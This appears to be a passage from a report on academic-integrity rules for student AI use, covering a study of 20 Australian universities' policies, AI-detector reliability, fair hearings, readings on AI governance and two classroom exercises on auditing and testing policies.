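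Twelve of the cases combine four amounts of AI help with three kinds of disclosure. The AI produces an outline, rewords the student's writing, drafts one paragraph that the student keeps, or writes most of a first draft. The student fully declares the help, says nothing, or makes a false declaration. In the other three cases, a student finds sources with AI and checks them, hands in references that the AI invented, or uses AI for an outline although the assignment bans AI.

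The rules came from 138 documents, 59 binding and 79 guidance, that Poudyal collected on 21 and 22 July 2026. Poudyal read the binding documents first, then added the guidance, and put each combination of case and university into one of five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly permitted | Permission without conditions | 0 | 0% |
| Permitted with conditions | Permission if the student meets stated requirements | 27 | 9.0% |
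| Potential policy breach | A rule may apply, but its scope is unclear | 97 | 32.3% |
| Clearly prohibited | A rule directly forbids it | 120 | 40.0% |
| Indeterminate | The documents give no answer or contradict each other | 56 | 18.7% |

Any condition on AI use, such as declaring it or getting a teacher's approval, moved a case into the second row. The cases also include an assignment that bans AI but none that expressly allows it. The zero in the first row therefore does not mean that Australian universities ban AI. The 40.0% also partly reflects the choice of cases, since four of the 15 involve a false declaration and one involves invented references.

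Only the second and fourth rows give a student a firm answer. The "potential breach" and "indeterminate" rows together make up 153 of the 300 classifications, so about half the time a careful reader of all the documents couldn't tell whether the student had broken a rule.

Binding rules did not address AI in 100 of the 300 combinations, and guidance clarified 88 of those. Anyone who searches only a university's formal policies for "AI" will therefore miss many of the answers students rely on. But guidance has less authority than binding rules, and a student facing a penalty can reasonably question whether guidance on a web page could prohibit what they did.

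The binding rules at Curtin University and RMIT University did not address any of the 15 cases. Under Curtin's guidance, students needed written permission to use AI, and only one of its cases was indeterminate. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course instructions but did not specify what applies if those instructions don't cover the case, and ten of its cases were indeterminate. Curtin's one-sentence default probably accounts for most of this difference.

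### How much the universities disagreed

Poudyal measured disagreement between universities with *normalised entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) / ln(5)

Here pᵢ is the share of universities in category i, and dividing by ln(5) keeps the result between 0 and 1 because there are five categories. H is 0 if all 20 universities fall into one category and 1 if four fall into each. If they split 10–10 between two categories, both shares are 0.5, the sum is ln(2), and H is ln(2)/ln(5), or about 0.43.

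| Case | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Prohibited | Indeterminate | H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline, declared | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 0.70 |
| Language rewriting, declared | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One AI paragraph, declared | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Most of a draft, falsely declared | 0 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Sources found with AI, then checked | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0.38 |
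| Outline, declared, but the assignment bans AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

H can be low because most universities have no answer, as with finding sources with AI, where 16 of them had none. H also ignores how far apart the categories are. It is 0.43 for a 10–10 split between "permitted with conditions" and "prohibited" and also for one between "potential breach" and "prohibited", although the first split matters much more to students.

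The rules were clearest about AI-written text that stays in the finished work, and least clear about planning and research. Declaring the AI use often made no difference to how the rules treated it. When Poudyal removed the declaration from the rewriting case, 14 of the 20 universities stayed in the same category, and 16 did in the case where AI wrote most of a draft. If a university forbids a use unless a teacher has approved it, declaring it afterwards doesn't make it allowed.

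### Two readers, 75 cases and 32 disagreements

An AI agent retrieved passages and suggested classifications, and Poudyal personally reviewed the 201 that seemed doubtful. A second person classified 75 of the 300 combinations without AI and without seeing the first classifications. The two agreed on 43 of the 75, or 57.3%.

Two coders will sometimes agree even if they are guessing. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, and is 0 if agreement is no better than chance and 1 if it is perfect. Here it was 0.395, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.54. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 29%, and the coders got about 40% of the way from there to full agreement. Poudyal calls this moderate, which slightly overstates it.

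The exact shares in the first table are therefore uncertain. In ten of the 75 combinations, Poudyal chose "indeterminate" and the second coder chose "permitted with conditions". If they differed this way at the same rate across all 300, about 40 classifications would change, more than doubling the 9.0%. In another 11, the second coder saw a clear prohibition where Poudyal saw only a potential breach. The contrast between Curtin and RMIT also depends partly on a boundary that the coders disagreed about, although the difference in wording is clear. The finding that every university upholds an explicit ban looks much more reliable.

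The categories, the documents or both could have caused the low agreement. If the documents did, the result supports the study's main point, because students have less time than researchers and no codebook. A school can test its own draft for this problem by asking two teachers and a few students to classify the same cases separately, then revising the wording wherever they disagree.

Poudyal chose the 20 universities for variety, so the sample doesn't represent the whole sector. The study covers what universities publish and doesn't examine how they punish people.

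### Defaults in Canada and gaps in 91 policies

*Silent on Code?* (Ho, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split over defaults in guidance from 13 polytechnics and 14 research universities in Canada, as it stood on 1 October 2026. Eight of the polytechnics but only four of the universities forbid AI unless the instructor permits it. Four polytechnics and nine universities leave the decision to the instructor without a default, and McGill states explicitly that there should be none.

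An AI system did the coding under the researchers' direction. When it recoded a sample, its new codes matched the original ones 88.4% of the time, which is evidence of consistency but not of accuracy. The groups are also small, so the difference between eight of 13 and four of 14 is only suggestive.

Banning AI use without permission protects exams, but students who ask for permission need a quick answer. Allowing AI use that students declare encourages them to practise with it, but some will think a declaration excuses any use. A school could reasonably require permission for graded work and a declaration for everything else, as long as students can tell which rule applies.

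Rules for staff vary even more. About half of the Canadian institutions address putting students' work into AI tools. Kwantlen Polytechnic University requires the student's explicit consent, and Sheridan bars tools that sell students' data or train on it. The Southern Alberta Institute of Technology treats enrollment as consent for staff to submit students' writing to an approved tool for feedback. This is convenient for staff, but a student who objects has little choice except to leave.

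In *Beyond Detection* (2026), Díaz, Linio and colleagues at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid coded 91 university policies to look for broader gaps. The policies, 75 of them American, came from a collection kept by a teaching centre at Western University. Of the 91 policies, 73% covered teaching, 56% governance and 16% operations, such as budgets and computing infrastructure. Only four covered all three.

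The 16% may be too low, because universities often put such matters in separate IT documents. But where the gap is real, it causes trouble. If a policy allows "approved tools" but nobody has the job or the money to approve one, students who follow the rules have nothing to use, and others use whatever they pay for at home.

Díaz and colleagues found that only 14% of the 91 policies dealt with data protection, whereas Ho and colleagues found that 24 of the 27 Canadian institutions mentioned privacy. The most likely reason for the difference is that Ho and colleagues read up to four documents per institution. Díaz and colleagues also found that only 3% of the policies told people to check AI output for errors, and that 26% named ChatGPT, which will make those policies outdated.

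### Redrafting "use AI honestly"

Suppose the school's English department starts from the principle "use AI honestly" and needs a rule for an essay on a novel. The essay tests whether pupils can choose evidence from the book and argue from it in their own sentences. The first draft of the rule is:

> You may use AI for this essay if you say at the end how you used it.

The department tries it on three cases.

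| Case | Result under the first draft | What the department wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pupil has a chatbot correct her spelling and doesn't mention it, because she thinks of it as a spellchecker | Breach | Allowed |
| A pupil has a chatbot write two of his five paragraphs and says so | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A pupil asks a chatbot for quotations and says so, but two of them aren't in the book | Allowed | Allowed, but she has to check them |

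The draft gives the wrong result every time. The biggest hole is that it treats disclosure as permission, and the word "honestly" led the department straight into it. The boy who declares two AI paragraphs has been perfectly honest. The reason to forbid them is that his teacher can't mark an argument he didn't write, and that reason comes from the purpose of the essay. The department tries again:

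> 1. You may use AI to correct spelling, grammar and punctuation without mentioning it.
> 2. You may use AI to find passages in the book. You must say so at the end and check every quotation against the book. You are responsible for mistakes.
> 3. You may not hand in a plan or a sentence that AI wrote, even if you declare it.
> 4. You may use AI for anything else only if your English teacher agrees first.
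> 5. If you forget to declare something, your teacher will ask you to add it. A false declaration breaks this rule even if the use was allowed.

This version gives the right result in all three cases. In a fourth case, a pupil pastes in her own paragraph and asks the chatbot to make it sound better. One teacher calls this correcting grammar, which point 1 allows, but another says the AI wrote the new sentences, which point 3 forbids. Poudyal's 20 universities were also split four ways on language rewriting.

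The department can close the gap by adding "Don't ask it to rephrase your sentences" to point 1. It might also make an exception for pupils who are still learning English, if it cares more about their ideas than their phrasing. Either choice is defensible, but pupils need to know the rule before they start writing.

### When a teacher's discretion helps

Poudyal found that the written rules in existing policies gave teachers some discretion in 204 of the 300 combinations. This is often sensible, because a teacher knows what a task is supposed to test.

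A central office writing mainly about essays would be unlikely, for example, to think of the rules a programming course needs. Only 12 of the 27 Canadian institutions mention code in their guidance, and none gives substantive advice on marking code that AI helped to write. Ho and colleagues suggest wording that a course could adopt, such as allowing AI to complete and explain code in lab sessions but not to generate full solutions to graded assignments.

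Letting teachers decide works well if they do so in advance, in writing, and in terms that mean the same thing throughout the school. The Madrid university is defining three labels for tasks: AI is forbidden, allowed with disclosure, or required. The school defines the labels once, and the teacher picks one for each task. Requiring AI commits the school to supplying a tool.

Teachers' discretion over AI use is much riskier after a student has handed in the work than before. If a teacher sets no rule and later decides whether a student's use of AI was allowed, two students who did the same thing can get different results because they were in different classes. A default rule that applies when the teacher sets none prevents most of these cases, and an appeal to someone other than the teacher can correct some of the others.

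### Detectors as evidence

Schools and universities have often relied on AI-text detectors, software that estimates from a text's wording whether AI produced it, to enforce their rules. The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, warns that this figure may not apply to current detectors. He also points out that a score of "98% AI-generated" could mean a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay, a 98% chance that the student used AI at some point, or that 98% of the text looks like AI.

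Newer detectors are better at distinguishing human writing from text written entirely by AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 academic abstracts. Neither flagged any of the original abstracts, which date from 2013 to 2015, before AI could write such text. Pangram caught about 97% of the new abstracts that AI wrote from the papers, and GPTZero caught about 85%.

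When AI only reworked abstracts that people had written themselves, the two products flagged between 38% and 80% of the results, depending on the product and the period. When the researchers ran AI-written text through a "humaniser", software that disguises AI writing, the products flagged 4% or less. A student who uses AI to polish her own work, as some policies allow, may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write everything and then disguises it. The study tested abstracts rather than student essays, and the AI did more than correct grammar, so the rates in a school could be quite different.

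Human editing can also change AI detectors' scores. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional English editing. Some of the 13 detectors gave the edited texts higher AI scores and others gave them lower ones, although the authors and content were the same.

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, which is 9 essays. If the detector catches 97 of the AI essays, 97 of its 106 flags are right. If all 100 AI essays have been through a humaniser and the detector catches 4, only 4 of its 13 flags are right. The teacher sees the same kind of score in both cases and doesn't know which one applies.

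Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of student work through Turnitin's detector in autumn 2024. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, estimates that even a 1% error rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. The estimate assumes that students wrote nearly all the work themselves. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing board ended with no finding against the student because the accuser's only evidence was a detector result. The university cancelled the detector in February 2026. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, the WSU Faculty Senate accepts the reasons but complains about losing the detector mid-semester with very little warning.

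Other universities are also moving away from AI detectors. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will stop using its detector from 2027, according to *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (CNA, 2026). *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some South African universities have dropped detectors and that many others refuse to treat their results as conclusive. In Canada, seven of the 14 research universities discourage or don't support detectors, and the other seven don't mention them. Three polytechnics, however, allow them with caution.

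### What a fair hearing needs

A detector score is especially weak evidence when the procedure for handling the case is poor. In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a first-year student's essay a zero after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100%. The student denied using AI to write it and sent results from two other detectors that classified it as human-written. The university's integrity officer found against him and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The same officer then rejected his appeal.

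In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding in January. She held that the officer had ignored the student's evidence and that an appeal to the person who made the decision was not a real appeal. The professor had also weakened the case by emailing the student that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision.

The case also depended on which of Adelphi's codes applied. The university argued that only its academic integrity code did. But its general conduct code, which gave students the right to an adviser and a meaningful hearing, did not exclude academic cases, so the judge applied both. A sentence stating which code covers which cases could have settled that point in advance, though it wouldn't have saved the appeal. The judge did not rule on whether detectors are reliable.

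The University of Minnesota won a similar dispute without a detector, even though its penalty was far heavier than a workshop. It had expelled a doctoral student whose exam answers didn't match his earlier writing and used ideas that the course hadn't covered. Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* explains that the student had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal.

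Under Washington State University's *Detecting and Reporting Misconduct Related to Generative AI*, a teacher who suspects misuse must gather evidence, tell the student what the allegation is and try to meet them. The teacher can report a breach only if it more likely than not occurred, and the student can appeal to a separate board. A school could copy this procedure almost unchanged.

### Rules that somebody can check

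A fair hearing can't supply missing evidence, so England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), wants universities to change the tasks they set. Its report *Making AI work for students* (2026), published in November with Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching, draws on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) quotes the report's finding that students can complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with AI and "limited engagement". The regulator now expects "secure" assessment, which in many cases will mean tests without AI, according to *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

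Supervised exams make a ban on AI much easier to enforce, but *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites research showing that they don't prevent all cheating. They are also a poor test of some skills, such as revising an argument over two weeks.

The English department can keep its essay and still enforce point 3 to some extent. It could ask pupils to save their drafts, then talk for five minutes with a few pupils chosen at random and with anyone whose essay looks unlike their classwork. Talking to a whole class of 30 would take two and a half hours. A pupil who chose her own evidence can usually explain why she picked one quotation over another. A nervous pupil may do badly at this, so the department should consider the drafts as well as the conversation. Pupils soon learn which rules nobody checks, so if the department can't spare the time, it should probably drop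 point 3 for homework and test argument in class.

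## Choosing published accounts for teaching and for policy work

Far more material exists for teaching staff, students and officials how AI rules work than anyone has time to read. Most of it is good on only one or two of the steps between a principle and an enforced rule, so the best choice depends on which step the reader is working on.

### Five criteria

No single account covers every step well, from choosing principles to applying a rule day to day. An account that stops at principles can still be worth reading, but someone who has to write a requirement will also need one that goes further.

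It helps to separate what an account's writers observed from what they recommend. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*, for example, is a set of eight free workbooks for the public sector. Their case studies resemble real public-sector uses but do not describe specific projects. They are good material for practice but not evidence that the institute's methods work.

The date an account gives for the start of the high-risk duties is a quick test of whether it reflects current EU law. Chumachenko and colleagues give August 2026, which was still the law when they published in February 2026. *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Ethics and Policy of Artificial Intelligence* came out in February 2025, before the code of practice for general-purpose models and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act.

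A teacher should check the licence as well as the price. The licence for the Turing workbooks lets anyone rewrite them and share the new version, as long as they credit the institute and keep the same licence. The 460-page handbook is also free to copy. The free draft of Chesterman's chapter is marked for private use only, so a teacher should link to it rather than hand out copies.

A published account can serve the interests of the group that wrote it. The University of Hong Kong's *AI Ethics Frameworks for Schools* lists one set of principles from a software industry association and another from NASUWT, a British teachers' union. The association's principles include not replacing the educator with AI, while the union's include protecting teachers' jobs. These commitments differ because a school could keep a teacher in every classroom and still employ fewer teachers. Serving an interest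 is no reason to reject an account, and a class could learn more from comparing these two lists than from either alone.

### Twelve accounts compared

The table applies the first three criteria. It includes a university course design, *AI Governance in Higher Education*, by Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), and the European Commission's 2022 guidelines on AI for educators, which the Hong Kong list describes.

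| Account | Steps it covers best | What it rests on | Missing or out of date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weuts and colleagues | Principles, law and oversight | Review of other research | EU law as of September 2025 |
| Alan Turing Institute workbooks | Responsibility inside a public body | Invented case studies | Written before the AI Act became law |
| *Cambridge Handbook* | Principles and law | Scholarly analysis | EU law as of early 2025 |
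| Chesterman | Whether and when to legislate | Legal and historical examples | AI Act still a draft; little on enforcement |
| Chumachenko and colleagues | Choice of instrument | Comparison of official documents | Old dates for the AI Act |
| Commission guidelines for educators | Day-to-day use in schools | School scenarios | Written before the AI Act became law |
| UNESCO guidance on generative AI | Advice to ministries and schools | Policy advice | No binding duties |
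| Council of Europe recommendation on AI literacy | What to teach | Policy advice | No binding duties; policy tools still to come |
| Mittelstadt | Limits of principles | Comparison with medicine | Accountability before the AI Act |
| Gerchick and colleagues | Requirements and audits | 116 published audits | Covers one city's law |
| Schiff and colleagues | Responsibility inside a company | Earlier research and a case study | Published in 2020 |
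| Poudyal | Applying rules to students | 300 classifications | Written rules only, as of July 2026 |

The biggest gap in the published accounts is supervision. Gerchick and colleagues come closest to filling it, but a reader who wants to know what goes wrong inside a regulator would also benefit from a summary of the New York State Comptroller's audit.

### For a school teacher

*Ethical AI in Education*, a narrative review, argues that general statements about AI ethics are not enough for schools because technical measures miss much of what makes education good, such as relationships and a learner's stage of development. A teacher should therefore start with an account written for schools.

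The Commission's guidelines are probably the best first choice. They give teachers questions to ask in six situations, including scoring essays with automated tools. The department could answer those questions for its own marking system in one staff meeting. The guidelines don't set a limit such as 3 points, so the department would still have to write the requirement. They also came out in 2022, before most pupils had a chatbot to help with homework.

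The Alan Turing Institute's accountability workbook suits a longer workshop. Its example is an educational platform, where the teacher's screen shows that 23 of 28 students are engaging and that the average score is 59%. Participants read the key concepts in advance and then work in groups, and the facilitator gets a separate version with notes. The institute wrote the series mainly for civil servants, so a teacher will probably want to shorten the workbook. The "process log", a digital record of what a team did, is worth keeping because an inspector could ask to see it.

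Chesterman discusses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which make a good opening example for older pupils. A robot may not harm a human, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. In the 1942 story that introduced the laws, a conflict between the second and third paralyses a robot. Critics also object that the laws put duties on robots rather than on the people who make them. Pupils can check their school's AI policy for the same two faults: rules that conflict, and duties that nobody in particular has to carry out.

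The Council of Europe's report on AI and education, by Wayne Holmes and four co-authors, is useful for handouts because it allows non-commercial copying of extracts of up to 500 words. UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* is better for debate, for instance about what AI in schools means when a third of humanity is offline. UNESCO's separate lists of AI skills for teachers and students are more helpful for planning a curriculum than for planning a single lesson.

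### For a university lecturer

Weuts and colleagues offer the best starting structure for a course. They complain that universities teach engineers to build AI, lawyers to check compliance and social scientists to study its effects, with little contact between the three groups. Their curriculum puts ethics into technical teaching and adds projects, case studies and practical policy exercises.

The most useful part is a classification of failures into five types. Applied to the marking system, they might look like this:

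- **Data:** few of the essays used to train the system came from pupils who speak another language at home.
- **Goals:** the system rewards length because longer essays usually got higher marks.
- **Generalisation:** it marks last year's question well and this year's badly.
- **Human use:** teachers accept its marks without reading the essays.
- **Oversight:** nobody runs the re-marking check.

The classification stops students from blaming every failure on biased data. The course also surveys neural network designs, which a law class could mostly skip. Weuts and colleagues call their frameworks evidence-based but concede that the field lacks robust evidence about which teaching methods work.

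The *Cambridge Handbook*, edited by Nathalie Smuha, can supply much of the reading. It has chapters on fairness, data protection law, the AI Act (by Smuha and Karen Yeung) and education (by Inge Molenaar and three co-authors). Radboud University's announcement of the book quotes the view that AI in education should supplement human capabilities rather than replace them. Students could try to turn that view into a requirement.

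A lecturer with only five weeks could follow the steps in order:

1. Principles: Mittelstadt, and an attempt to write a requirement for "fair" marking.
2. Requirements: Gerchick and colleagues, and the first exercise below.
3. Law: the handbook's chapter on the AI Act, alongside the amended text of the Act.
4. Organisations: Schiff and colleagues, and one of Canada's published impact assessments.
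5. Daily use: Poudyal, and the second exercise below.

Students who compare the handbook's chapter with the amended Act will also see how quickly an account of the law goes out of date.

### For a policymaker

An official about to draft a rule should read the current law first, then Gerchick and colleagues, whose study best shows how a requirement that looks precise can go wrong once employers and auditors start using it. The official can leave handbooks until a specific question comes up.

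Chumachenko and colleagues give a good overview of what each international body has issued and how binding it is. Readers need to update its dates for high-risk systems and its account of the AI literacy duty. It also lists the Council of Europe's treaty as binding, but the treaty was not yet in force in late October 2026.

Chesterman is more useful to someone still deciding whether to legislate. His reasons for acting or waiting still hold up, but his remark that governments have been slow to pass AI laws is dated, as is his view that general AI is far beyond present capacities.

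A ministry that needs to train its own staff could use the Turing workbooks. Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) wrote the introductory one and tested the activities with help from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission. Public money paid for the series, and the institute isn't using the workbooks to sell software or audits.

The workbooks may not stay up to date, however. The Alan Turing Institute calls them "living documents", but it did its main update between 2021 and 2023. A spokesperson has since told The Stack that the institute will close, complete or spin out many projects that don't fit its new focus. According to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute 'not yet satisfactory'*, a review by the institute's public funder recommended a mission centred on national resilience, security and defence. The workbooks may survive, but a ministry that relies on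 them should save copies and plan to update them itself, as the licence allows.

### Does teaching AI ethics work?

There is reasonable evidence that courses improve what students know about AI ethics, but almost none on whether they change what people do at work.

*Ethics in AI Engineering Education* (Perez-Medina, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of university students, all published between 2021 and May 2025. Twenty reported improvements in ethical understanding, but only five of the 25 had a control group. Without one, it is hard to know whether students learned from the course, from the news or from answering similar questions twice.

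The studies used 88 sources of data. Half were either questionnaires given before or after the teaching or students' discussions and reflections, and only three were follow-up surveys. Some of the questionnaires mainly measured satisfaction. In one course, 84.6% of students said that role-play with ethical theories was an effective way to learn, but their opinion doesn't show that they learned.

An online module for science and engineering students produced one of the better results. Their average score on a knowledge test rose from 6.37 to 10.26 out of 12. Their ratings of their own awareness rose much less, from 3.69 to 4.00, which suggests that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test.

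The figure of 20 out of 25 is also not a success rate for ethics teaching, because some of the studies were mostly about learning with AI. In one, students made podcasts in English with AI's help. In another, nursing students who worked without AI did better on ethical standards than those who used it. That result is a useful warning about studying with AI, but weak evidence about whether an ethics course works.

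The review lists 19 of its 25 studies as measuring behaviour but gives this as 42%, although 19 of 25 is 76%. The percentage probably comes from dividing by 45, the number of times the reviewers assigned a study to a type of learning outcome. "Behavioural" is a category of learning outcome here, and none of the results concerns what students did in a later job. The closest any study came to testing conduct was a simulated health crisis, in which students departed from an AI system's ranking of three patients and tried to care for them all. The exercise recorded what students did during it but didn't test whether the teaching had changed their behaviour.

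Studies outside the review have similar limits. *We Are AI* (2025) evaluated a course for adults without technical training. All the respondents reported at least a moderate improvement in their understanding, but only 30 people completed surveys both before and after the course. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) relied on surveys at the end of the course, with no earlier measurements for comparison. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) tested group discussions that included AI characters. It also had no control group, so novelty may explain part of the gain, and it cites earlier research showing that short-term gains from ethics training don't necessarily last.

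A school could test its training more convincingly by comparing trained and untrained teachers on the planted-error check. Suppose 40 teachers review AI marks. The school picks 20 at random to train this term and trains the other 20 after the test. Three months after the first group's training, all 40 review essays with planted errors. If the trained teachers catch 80% of the errors and the others catch 60%, the training probably helped. If both groups catch 60%, the school should try something else.

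### Exercise 1: recalculate an audit

This exercise takes about 90 minutes. The class needs a spreadsheet and the open dataset of bias audits published under New York City's Local Law 144. The exercise starts with an invented audit of software that screens call centre applicants, in which the auditor has made a mistake.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Published impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
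| White men | 400 | 200 | 1.00 |
| White women | 350 | 189 | 1.08 |
| Black men | 100 | 41 | 0.82 |
| Black women | 120 | 54 | 0.90 |
| Sex or race not recorded | 50 | Not published | None |

Students answer four questions:

1. What should the four ratios be?
2. What did the auditor do wrong, and which published number gives it away?
3. How many more Black men would have had to advance for their ratio to reach 0.8?
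4. How much could the 50 unrecorded applicants change that ratio?

The selection rates are 0.50, 0.54, 0.41 and 0.45. White women have the highest rate, so the correct ratios, in the order of the table, are 0.93, 1.00, 0.76 and 0.83. The auditor divided by the rate for white men instead, which is why one of the auditor's ratios is above 1. This mistake raised the ratio for Black men from 0.76 to 0.82, above the four-fifths threshold.

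If three more Black men had advanced, that would have been enough, since 44 out of 100 gives a ratio of 0.81. For the last question, suppose all 50 unrecorded applicants were Black men. If none of them advanced, the rate for Black men is 41/150 and the ratio falls to 0.51. If all of them advanced, the rate is 91/150, the highest of any group, and the ratio is 1. Both cases are unlikely, but the published table doesn't rule out either.

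Each group of students then picks a real audit from the dataset, choosing one that gives the number of applicants in each group. They repeat the calculation and note how many people have missing data, then write two sentences telling a rejected applicant what the audit found, without using the words "passed", "fair" or "unbiased". Most will find the writing harder than the arithmetic, because the ratio doesn't show who was qualified. A class that wants to explore further what "fair" could mean can use the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), which takes its examples from healthcare.

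### Exercise 2: test your own institution's policy

This one takes an hour and needs only the institution's published rules and one case, adapted from Poudyal's method:

> Leila records a lecture on her phone. An AI tool turns the recording into notes and suggests three arguments for her essay. She picks one, finds her own sources and writes every sentence herself. The assignment instructions don't mention AI, and she doesn't mention using it.

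A school can replace the lecture with a lesson. Each participant works alone for 20 minutes and fills in a sheet.

| Question | What to write down |
| --- | --- |
| Which documents apply to Leila? | Titles and dates |
| Are they binding? | Binding, guidance or unclear |
| Which sentence decides the case? | The exact words, or "none" |
| What is the verdict? | Permitted, permitted with conditions, possible breach, prohibited or no answer |
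| What should she have done to be safe? | One action she could take before the deadline |
| Who would hear her appeal? | A job title |

Participants then compare sheets in pairs. Careful readers can reach different verdicts, and Poudyal's two coders agreed on only a little over half of their cases. When their verdicts differ, the pair looks for the sentence they read differently or the document that only one of them found. People who look only at the rules on cheating, for example, may miss a separate rule on recording lectures.

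Next, the facilitator changes one fact at a time. In the first variation, Leila declares her use of the tool at the end of her essay. In the second, the instructions say "no AI-generated text". That wording may not cover her, because she wrote the text herself and took only the argument from AI.

To finish, the group agrees on the right verdict and rewrites the sentence that caused the most trouble. Someone who wasn't in the room then judges the case using the new sentence. If they reach the intended verdict, the group can send the sentence to whoever is responsible for the policy.
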